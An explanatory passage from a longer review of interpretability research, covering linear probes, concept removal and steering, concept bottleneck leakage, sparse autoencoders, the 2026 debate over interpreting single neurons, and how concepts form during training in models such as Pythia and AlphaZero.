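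In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can detect a concept when none of its training pictures contain it. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet-50, the network that relied more on texture than shape in Geirhos's experiment. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless pictures that this probe had misclassified as containing horses, and trained another probe to separate these from ordinary horseless pictures. Across the 148 objects, the probes trained without their object recognised it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

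The two sets of probes had also learned similar directions. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity between "sink" and "toilet", whose pictures tend to show the same kind of room, was only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious features. Some of the overlap could come from more relevant features, since a picture that a probe mistakes for a horse might show a cow, and legs and hair have more to do with horses than a pasture does.

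Backgrounds, however, are clearly spurious cues. When the researchers gave the test pictures random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. The oddness of the new pictures can account for part of the drop, since even probes trained on outlines of each object fell from 63% to 59%. But the researchers also mapped which parts of a picture each probe relied on. The "car" probe relied partly on stretches of road, and the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

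Like the tank classifier, a probe is a learner whose examples fit more than one concept. In this experiment, each picture produced far more activations than there were pictures, so the probes separated their training examples perfectly for all 148 objects, and many other directions would have done so too. The probes had still found something real, since small steps in the "dog" direction raised ResNet-50's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and for most other classes only about half the time.

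### Removing and adding a concept

As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, even a probe that has found the right concept may be reading information that the network ignores. To test for this, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions that encode a feature, removed them from a language model's activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, and uses selectivity alongside its own measure, Concept Energy.

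To remove a single direction v of length 1, researchers replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

In the two-unit example, v · h is 2.6, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The product v · h′ is then zero, as it would be for any picture after this operation, so the probe no longer separates striped pictures from plain ones. If the network still recognises zebras as well as before, it probably did not depend on this direction. Researchers can also add the concept, which they call steering, by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding 2v in the example raises the probe's score from 0.6 to 2.6. If adding 2v also makes the network classify a plain horse as a zebra, the direction affects the output.

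According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, the company reported in April 2026 that it had found representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shown that they causally influence what the model writes. This is evidence that the model uses these concepts as well as represents them, though it does not imply that the model feels anything.

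Both positive and negative results can mislead. If removing a direction changes nothing, the network may hold the same information in another direction that the probe missed. If removing it does change something, the direction may have carried more than the concept. For example, removing a "horse" direction that is partly "pasture" also removes pasture. Adding a large multiple of a direction can push activations to values that no ordinary input produces, where the network's behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works. Researchers can guard against some of these errors by also removing or adding random directions of the same length, because the concept doesn't explain an effect that a random direction produces equally well.

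A direction can also fail to influence behaviour because later parts of the network are only weakly connected to it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This finding is preliminary, as Anthropic compares the results in these updates to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

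In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI research has the same problem. Probes, other ways of finding features and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

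### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Engineers can also build concepts into a network instead of searching for them afterwards. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, which make every prediction in two steps. An encoder turns the input x into scores c for a set of named concepts, and a predictor computes the label from those scores alone, y = f(c). The encoder is usually a large neural network, and the predictor is often a weighted sum that people can inspect.

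In an example from the survey, a model gives a picture of a living room a score of 0.8 for "bed". A user who notices the error can set the score to 0, and the model changes its answer to "living room" without retraining. The model computes the label only from these scores, so there is little doubt that it uses them, but a score may still not measure the concept it is named after.

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input provides no further information about the label (y ⊥ x | c). If the list of concepts is incomplete, the model may lose accuracy, or the missing information may leak through the scores.

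To see how, suppose the labels include "bedroom" and "hotel room" and none of the named concepts distinguishes them. Engineers often train both parts of the model together on the sum

loss = label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Let λ be 1, and let both losses be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The encoder could learn to give "bed" a score of 0.97 in bedrooms and 0.91 in hotel rooms. Both scores correctly indicate a bed, and the lower one adds only about 0.06 to the concept loss. But the predictor can give this small difference a large weight and use it to tell the rooms apart. Without it, the model would have to guess between two labels, and if they were equally common, its label loss would be about 0.69 per picture. Training therefore favours a "bed" score that also carries information about the type of room.

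A user who sees 0.91 cannot know this. If the user is sure there is a bed and sets the score to 1, the model will change its answer from "hotel room" to "bedroom" for a reason the user could not have foreseen. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the predictor would block this particular leak, but the model would again have no basis for choosing between the two rooms. Engineers could instead add a concept that distinguishes them. Knab and colleagues explain that this is difficult in general because the set of concepts has to be large enough to solve the task and small enough for people to inspect.

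### Sparse autoencoders

Bottlenecks and probes both require someone to name the concepts in advance. To find concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers first looked at single neurons, the units in a network's layers. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network gives each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. A network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons this way, because a space of n dimensions has at most n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

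A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

a = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Da + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The list a holds the strengths of the m features, and m is much larger than the number of activations in x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how badly the features reconstruct the original activation. The other term penalizes every active feature, so that most strengths end up at zero. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what those inputs have in common.

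The objective doesn't refer to human concepts, and different dictionaries can satisfy it about equally well. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe how a small change in the dictionary size, the penalty for active features or even the random starting values can produce a very different set of features with a similar reconstruction error. Automatic interpretability scores don't settle which dictionary is better either, since random dictionaries can score about as well as learned ones.

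A two-dimensional example shows how enlarging a dictionary can change what its existing features respond to. Suppose one axis of the activation space stands for "dog" and the other for "brown", so a brown dog has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature along each axis reconstructs it perfectly with strengths 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary gains a third feature of length 1 that points halfway between the axes, this feature alone reconstructs the brown dog perfectly with a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training will favour the lower penalty, so the "dog" feature will stay at zero for brown dogs. Someone who named the feature "dog" from its strongest examples would not see this gap.

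In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a more general one that should also activate. In a related effect, splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Both can occur without any change in the network, so a missing "dog" feature may reflect the choice of dictionary rather than a gap in what the network represents.

Rocchi and colleagues suggest using concept bottleneck models as a partial check on the autoencoder's dictionary of features. They test whether a few features, added together with positive weights, can reproduce the direction that a bottleneck model learned for a named concept. If none of the expected concepts can be found this way, there is reason to doubt the whole dictionary. The check cannot prove a dictionary right, because the named concepts reflect the choices and mistakes of the people who labelled them, but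 it gives researchers a reason to prefer one dictionary over another that reconstructs the activations equally well.

### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Whether a feature has learned "dog" also depends on how good a match one requires. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) treat a human concept as a set C of points in activation space. They compare C with a region θ where a chosen feature or group of features is active, and define three ways of learning a concept, each stricter than the last.

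Detection requires the region to cover the concept, so that practically none of the observed cases of the concept fall outside it (μ(C \ θ) = 0). This is easy to achieve, since a feature active for every input would detect every concept. Separation also requires the region to exclude the observed cases that don't belong to the concept. Approximation requires the region to fit the concept closely throughout the space, including parts with no observed data.

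In the example above, the "dog" feature fails even at detection, because it stays at zero for brown dogs. The gap between separation and approximation matters more for safety. In the tank example's training photographs, every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. A feature active for Soviet tanks in any weather and a feature active for anything in sunshine would both separate the Soviet tanks perfectly in these photographs, but only the first could also approximate the concept. The ambiguity in a network's training examples therefore recurs when researchers use examples to interpret its features. Zhang and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data, so it is more useful as a way of stating what a feature has learned than as evidence about real models.

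### A return to single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, researchers could use the network's own neurons instead of choosing between dictionaries.

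Nick Cammarata made the boldest version of this argument in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, but now thinks that he and others misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this stored the car for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. Almost all the neurons in the last layer of that image network, InceptionV1, were hard to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

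For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the change comes from better tools and newer models, but some comes from a different view of what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call this a random mixture, but its history shows one meaning growing out of another.

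These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could count as a single concept that applies more to some things than to others, or as several related concepts.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do and be used to predict when they will fire. In each layer, one Qwen model selects parts containing 4,096 neurons in total for a given piece of text. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of these neurons, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

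inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest for each piece of text. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, then, explaining a single prediction may require a very long list of them.

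A neuron affects the rest of a language model by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that the layers share. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about password-cracking software and questions about the Gospels. This makes it look like a mixture of concepts, but in both cases it contributes the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

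This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so this one is not a stricter version of his. A single contribution also does not always amount to a single concept in the ordinary sense, since a hacking tool and an evangelist have little in common except the name John. The finding does make it easier to say what a neuron does to the output, which is what matters for establishing use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers steered models by adding the contributions of selected neurons, and this worked about as well as methods that need training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

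testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, welcomes Goodfire's findings but recalls why researchers wanted to interpret models in the first place. One reason was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in just those situations, much as a feature can separate a concept on the observed data without approximating it elsewhere.

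### Interpreting examples and translating activations into text

Features and neurons don't come with names, so somebody has to interpret them, often by looking at examples that activate them strongly. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can tell from such examples how general a concept is. Thirty-three participants rated, from 0 to 100, the performance of what they believed was an AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. Müller had prepared all its answers by hand. Each answer came with five picture snippets that supposedly showed what the system had seen in the scene. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, participants might see any of the following sets.

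| Type of concept | What the five snippets showed | Average rating over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller had expected people to value the generalisation. A system that groups together everyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned what makes the scene dangerous, whereas one that misclassifies walking people as standing is wrong. But participants rated the two about equally, and both below the precise concept. They were not simply careless, since they noticed when the snippets got the position of the people wrong. They seem to have judged the snippets by their resemblance to the picture,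 giving no credit for generality.

The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and professional safety evaluators might do better. Many participants also based their ratings partly on the system's decision, not only on the snippets. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when using examples to find out which concept a network has learned. "Person on the tracks" and "person standing on the tracks" are different concepts, and a system that had learned only the narrower one might miss someone who was walking.

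Another approach is to translate activations directly into words. In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, language models it trains to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. A researcher can ask what an activation represents without first choosing a concept or collecting examples. But an oracle has learned from examples too, and a fluent answer could be a guess based on what usually goes with the text. Researchers therefore still have to check its answers on cases where the concept occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or the reverse. To find out whether the model uses the concept, they also have to change the activations.

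## How and when do concepts form during training?

Probes and dictionaries of features describe a network at a single moment. Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it trains, and researchers can apply the same tools to each checkpoint to see when a concept becomes detectable. It is less obvious why a concept forms at all, since a language model learns only by predicting text, without labels for which words are nouns or which subjects are plural.

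### How prediction errors build a distinction

Early in training, a model reading the sentence "The teachers near the desk are late" might give "is" and "are" a probability of 0.5 each after "desk". With the usual loss, the gradient for a word's score equals the word's probability, minus 1 if that word came next. The gradient is therefore 0.5 for "is" and −0.5 for "are", so the training step lowers the score of "is" and raises that of "are". After a singular subject, it does the reverse.

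Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activation that the weight multiplies. Some activations reflect details such as the desk, which is about as common with singular subjects as with plural ones, so their effects mostly cancel over thousands of sentences. The effects of activations that differ between singular and plural subjects add up. The error also passes back to earlier layers, where it moves the activations for singular and plural subjects in opposite directions. As the two groups move apart, later layers can make better use of the difference, which strengthens the signal to the earlier layers. Once the model gives "are" a probability of 0.9, the error has fallen to 0.1 and the difference grows more slowly.

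Training strengthens anything that helps predict the next word. The noun nearest to a verb is usually its subject, so training strengthens "the nearest noun is plural" along with the distinction a linguist would choose, "the subject is plural." The linguist's distinction has an advantage only in sentences like the one about the teachers, where the nearest noun is not the subject.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

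*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) calculates the order in which a network learns distinctions between items, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights with no activation function between them, so its output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, and the output ŷ lists its predicted properties.

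A slightly enlarged version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark, and only the rose has petals. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this information into independent patterns. Each pattern has a strength s and links a division of the items to the properties that go with it. Broad divisions have larger strengths because they involve more items and properties.

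If the weights start out small and random, the network's own version of each pattern has a strength a that starts near zero and changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ sets the time scale. The factor a reflects the feedback between layers, since each layer's gradient has to pass through the other. The factor s − a is the error that remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

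With a starting strength a₀ of 0.001, the patterns reach half their final strength at these times:

| Pattern | Strength s | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish or trees from flowers. Children seem to learn in a similar order. The order depends on the network's depth as well as the data, because a network with a single layer of weights brings every pattern to half strength at the same time, about 0.69τ into training.

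Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. For a while, the network treats the salmon as an animal but hardly distinguishes it from the canary. Since half the animals in the data fly, its prediction that the salmon flies rises to nearly 0.4 before falling back to zero, although no example showed a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones.

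The theory also gives a condition for learning a category at all. Suppose there are N₁ items and N₂ features, and a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ features. Each of these features occurs with probability p inside the category, and background features occur with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂).

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, coherence is 1.26 for a category of 40 items that share 40 features and 0.71 for a category of 30 items that share 30 features, so the network can learn only the larger category.

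Real networks are not linear, but an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about plants and animals showed the same order. The order matters for safety because it depends on how strong a pattern is in the data, not on whether anyone intended the network to learn it. This is another reason a network might learn the weather before the tanks, since the weather changes the brightness of nearly every pixel.

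### Chess concepts without human games

Language models learn from human writing, so it is not very surprising that they acquire human distinctions. AlphaZero is a harder test, because it learned chess only by playing against itself. Given a position, its network predicts the result of the game and the moves a search would favour. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on checkpoints from a million-step training run. Many of the concepts they probed for came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores things such as mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks and pins.

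Many of the concepts started to become readable around step 32,000. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score early in training, but by step 64,000 they explained more than 75% of its variance from activations ten layers into the network. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win from a few of the concepts. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at about step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important from step 32,000.

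Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked at games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought the step-32,000 version beat the step-16,000 version because it handled material better, and that the step-64,000 version handled king safety better than the step-32,000 version. His opinion is useful because it is based on the network's play rather than on probes, which could have detected something that only correlates with king safety.

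AlphaZero's opening play, however, developed in the opposite direction from that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, White nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over the following five centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. Some human concepts, including several about pawns, did not become readable in AlphaZero. It also learned concepts that people lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that are absent from human games, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply such concepts.

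### Measuring which concepts the loss is acting on

A probe can show when a concept becomes readable, but not whether the loss is acting on it at that point. Wang and colleagues designed Concept Energy to measure whether it is. They applied it to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, open language models with about 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Most checkpoints were at about twice the step of the previous one. Of the 12 concepts they studied, five were statistics about how often words occur alone or in sequences, four were grammatical, such as part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place.

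For each concept, a linear probe supplies k perpendicular directions, U, in an activation space of d dimensions. At thousands of points in a text, the researchers then calculate g, the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to the activation. The fraction of the squared gradient that lies along the concept's directions is

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

Random directions would capture a fraction k/d on average, so the measure compares π with that:

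OE = log₂[π / (k/d)].

Concept Energy subtracts the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task with random labels:

CE = OE(real) − OE(control).

In Pythia-410M, for example, d is 1,024 and the part-of-speech probe has 15 directions, so random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions captured 3% and the control probe's captured 1.5%, the Concept Energy would be 1. Actual values are usually smaller. From step 64 onwards, the median for part of speech was 0.38, so the real directions captured about 1.3 times as much as the control directions.

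Over the first 32 steps, Concept Energy in Pythia-1B was positive in 59% of the measurements across concepts, layers and checkpoints. From step 64 onwards, it was positive in 90%. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. This fits the idea that the loss acts on a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read. But the result depends on which moment in the Concept Energy curve one compares with the rise in selectivity:

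| Moment in the Concept Energy curve | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak is the natural way to date when the loss starts to act on a concept, but it is also the choice most likely to give an early date, because about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. For the frequency of single words, Concept Energy in one layer of Pythia-1B peaked early, fell, and rose again after the probe's performance had levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept may need continual reinforcement, or that a model may learn it at several points in training.

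They also compared these measures with Pythia-410M's behaviour on one grammatical concept, subject-verb agreement. Selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, which is too close to count as a difference. The model's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect sentences rose fastest only around step 1,414. A model can therefore carry readable information about grammatical number well before its choices reflect it. But the probe may have been reading something simpler than the subject's number. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe did not exceed that until later, reaching 93% after roughly 1,000 steps.

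Concept Energy also does not show that a model uses a concept, and, as with any probe, its directions can include correlates of the concept. The main results come from two models from the same family.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Concept Energy requires a list of concepts chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not, but training a separate one for each checkpoint produces dictionaries that are hard to match up. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Let aₜ be the activation at checkpoint t for a given piece of text. In a simple version,

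f = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖.

All checkpoints share the strengths f, but each has its own direction Dₜ,ᵢ for feature i. The last term penalises the length of that direction whenever the feature is active, so training shrinks it to nearly zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activation. Researchers can plot the length against t to see when the feature appears, strengthens or fades.

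In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues tracked features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. By then, the loss had fallen a long way, mainly because the models had learned how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, occurs. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature phase.

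Features that respond to the preceding word appeared early, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, and so help the model continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31) in a sample of 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity.

The researchers tested whether the model used these features by removing them and measuring the effect on tasks such as choosing the verb after "The teachers near the desk". In each task, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. Features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than those that mark a phrase such as "near the desk". These tests are stronger evidence of use than a probe's learning curve, though the tasks were simple.

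In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when individual features start to matter for grammar. For each feature at each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect by its total over the checkpoints they were comparing. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000 at about two million tokens per step.

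| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features generally shifted from detecting particular tokens to detecting abstract groups. Accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens and then stayed roughly level, but the features behind it kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language, while later ones covered several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

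These descriptions depend on how people interpret the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Bayazit and colleagues also used gradients to approximate the effect of removing each feature, instead of removing the features one by one. Ge and colleagues found that crosscoders, like sparse autoencoders, occasionally split one concept across several features, so a feature can disappear without the model losing the concept.

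### Do concepts appear suddenly?

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that all-or-nothing measures, such as an exact match with the right answer, can make gradual learning look abrupt. Suppose an answer has ten words and the model must get every one right. If its accuracy on each word rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

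Other jumps are real, even though the weights change smoothly. In the plant and animal example, the pattern that separates the two groups reaches half strength at 2.2τ. At half that time, it has grown about fortyfold but is still at about 2% of its final strength. Making the starting strength a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the time to reach half strength but doesn't change how long the main rise takes, so the jump looks sharper by comparison. Whether learning looks sudden here depends on whether one measures the early growth.

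Researchers have found similar hidden progress in small networks that learn arithmetic. Such a network may memorise its training examples long before its accuracy on new ones jumps, an effect known as grokking. The computation that produces the general solution starts forming before the jump and develops gradually. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a comparable delay in how language models learn grammar.

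Some concepts appear in language models within a short period of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked 35 categories of words in the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its final activations into word scores. All 35 became readable between training steps 128 and 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. Ge and colleagues found that some features emerged abruptly and others gradually in the same models.

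The difference may depend partly on how much information the model must combine to represent a concept. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, another open model, for moral distinctions. Pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" became separable abruptly, at about step 1,000. Pairs whose moral difference depended on context, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, became separable more gradually, from about step 5,000.

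### What a probe's learning curve leaves out

On the simpler pairs, accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. To find out whether anything was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. Activations in later layers are about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbs them less. Before correcting for this, later layers seemed far more robust than earlier ones, and robustness kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. The correction removed most of the difference between layers and most of the later change.

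The method was more informative for comparing models that were trained further on different texts. Probe accuracy was about the same for models trained on plain moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong", as for models trained on moral stories or on texts unrelated to morality. But noise easily disrupted the probe in 10 of the 16 layers in the models trained on plain statements, compared with 6 or 7 in the others.

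Probe accuracy can also stay level while the representation changes. Researchers usually train a new probe for each checkpoint, so two probes can be equally accurate while using different directions. Ge and colleagues found that most features in Pythia had directions after step 1,000 that were almost perpendicular to their directions before it. A monitor that relied on a direction from an early checkpoint might therefore stop working even though the model still represented the concept.

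A flat curve also doesn't imply that the model's output has stopped changing. Early in training, Pythia's predictions come to resemble the plain frequencies of words, as if the model were ignoring the context. Wang and colleagues found that the predictions matched these frequencies most closely at step 256 in Pythia-410M and at step 128 in Pythia-1B. The predictions then moved away from the frequencies, but probes could still read them from the activations for the rest of training.

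## Do models divide the world into the categories people use?

During training, a network can learn a stable distinction that differs from the one people make. It might group whales with sharks, for example, because they look alike. Such differences matter when people give instructions in ordinary words, since a system told to count the fish will also count whales if its concept of fish includes them. Researchers use the term concept alignment for agreement between an AI system's concepts and those of the people it deals with.

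### Why the categories might agree, and why they might not

The best-known argument for expecting models to share people's categories is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. To predict how a litre of gas will affect things elsewhere, one usually needs only its temperature, pressure and volume, not the position and velocity of every molecule. Wentworth's post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that for most systems, a similarly short summary contains nearly everything that matters far away. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people typically use, and many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that short summaries must often be enough, because otherwise science could not work the way it does.

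If the whole hypothesis is true, engineers can expect a capable system to have concepts close to ours. But a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. For example, botanists and cooks both have useful concepts of fruit, but only the botanists count tomatoes. The commenter was still optimistic that a system might learn a manageable number of useful abstractions, including ours. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions, which could be wrong even if the claim is true.

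Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, lists a related proposal by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that AI models will converge on a single representation of reality, even if they differ in design, data and training objective.

There are also reasons to expect differences. As Sotala noted, programs lack the bodily experience behind many human concepts, and some language models learn only from text. People also need concepts for getting food and looking after children, while a language model needs whatever helps it predict the next word. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), one of the inventors of concept activation vectors, points out that machines don't share basic facts of human life such as having a family and wanting to survive. If models do converge,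 it may be on something other than human concepts, for instance because their developers train them on similar text.

### Clusters of words

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The items come from three 1970s psychology studies, two of them by Rosch, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. The comparison required access to the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to encode words, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

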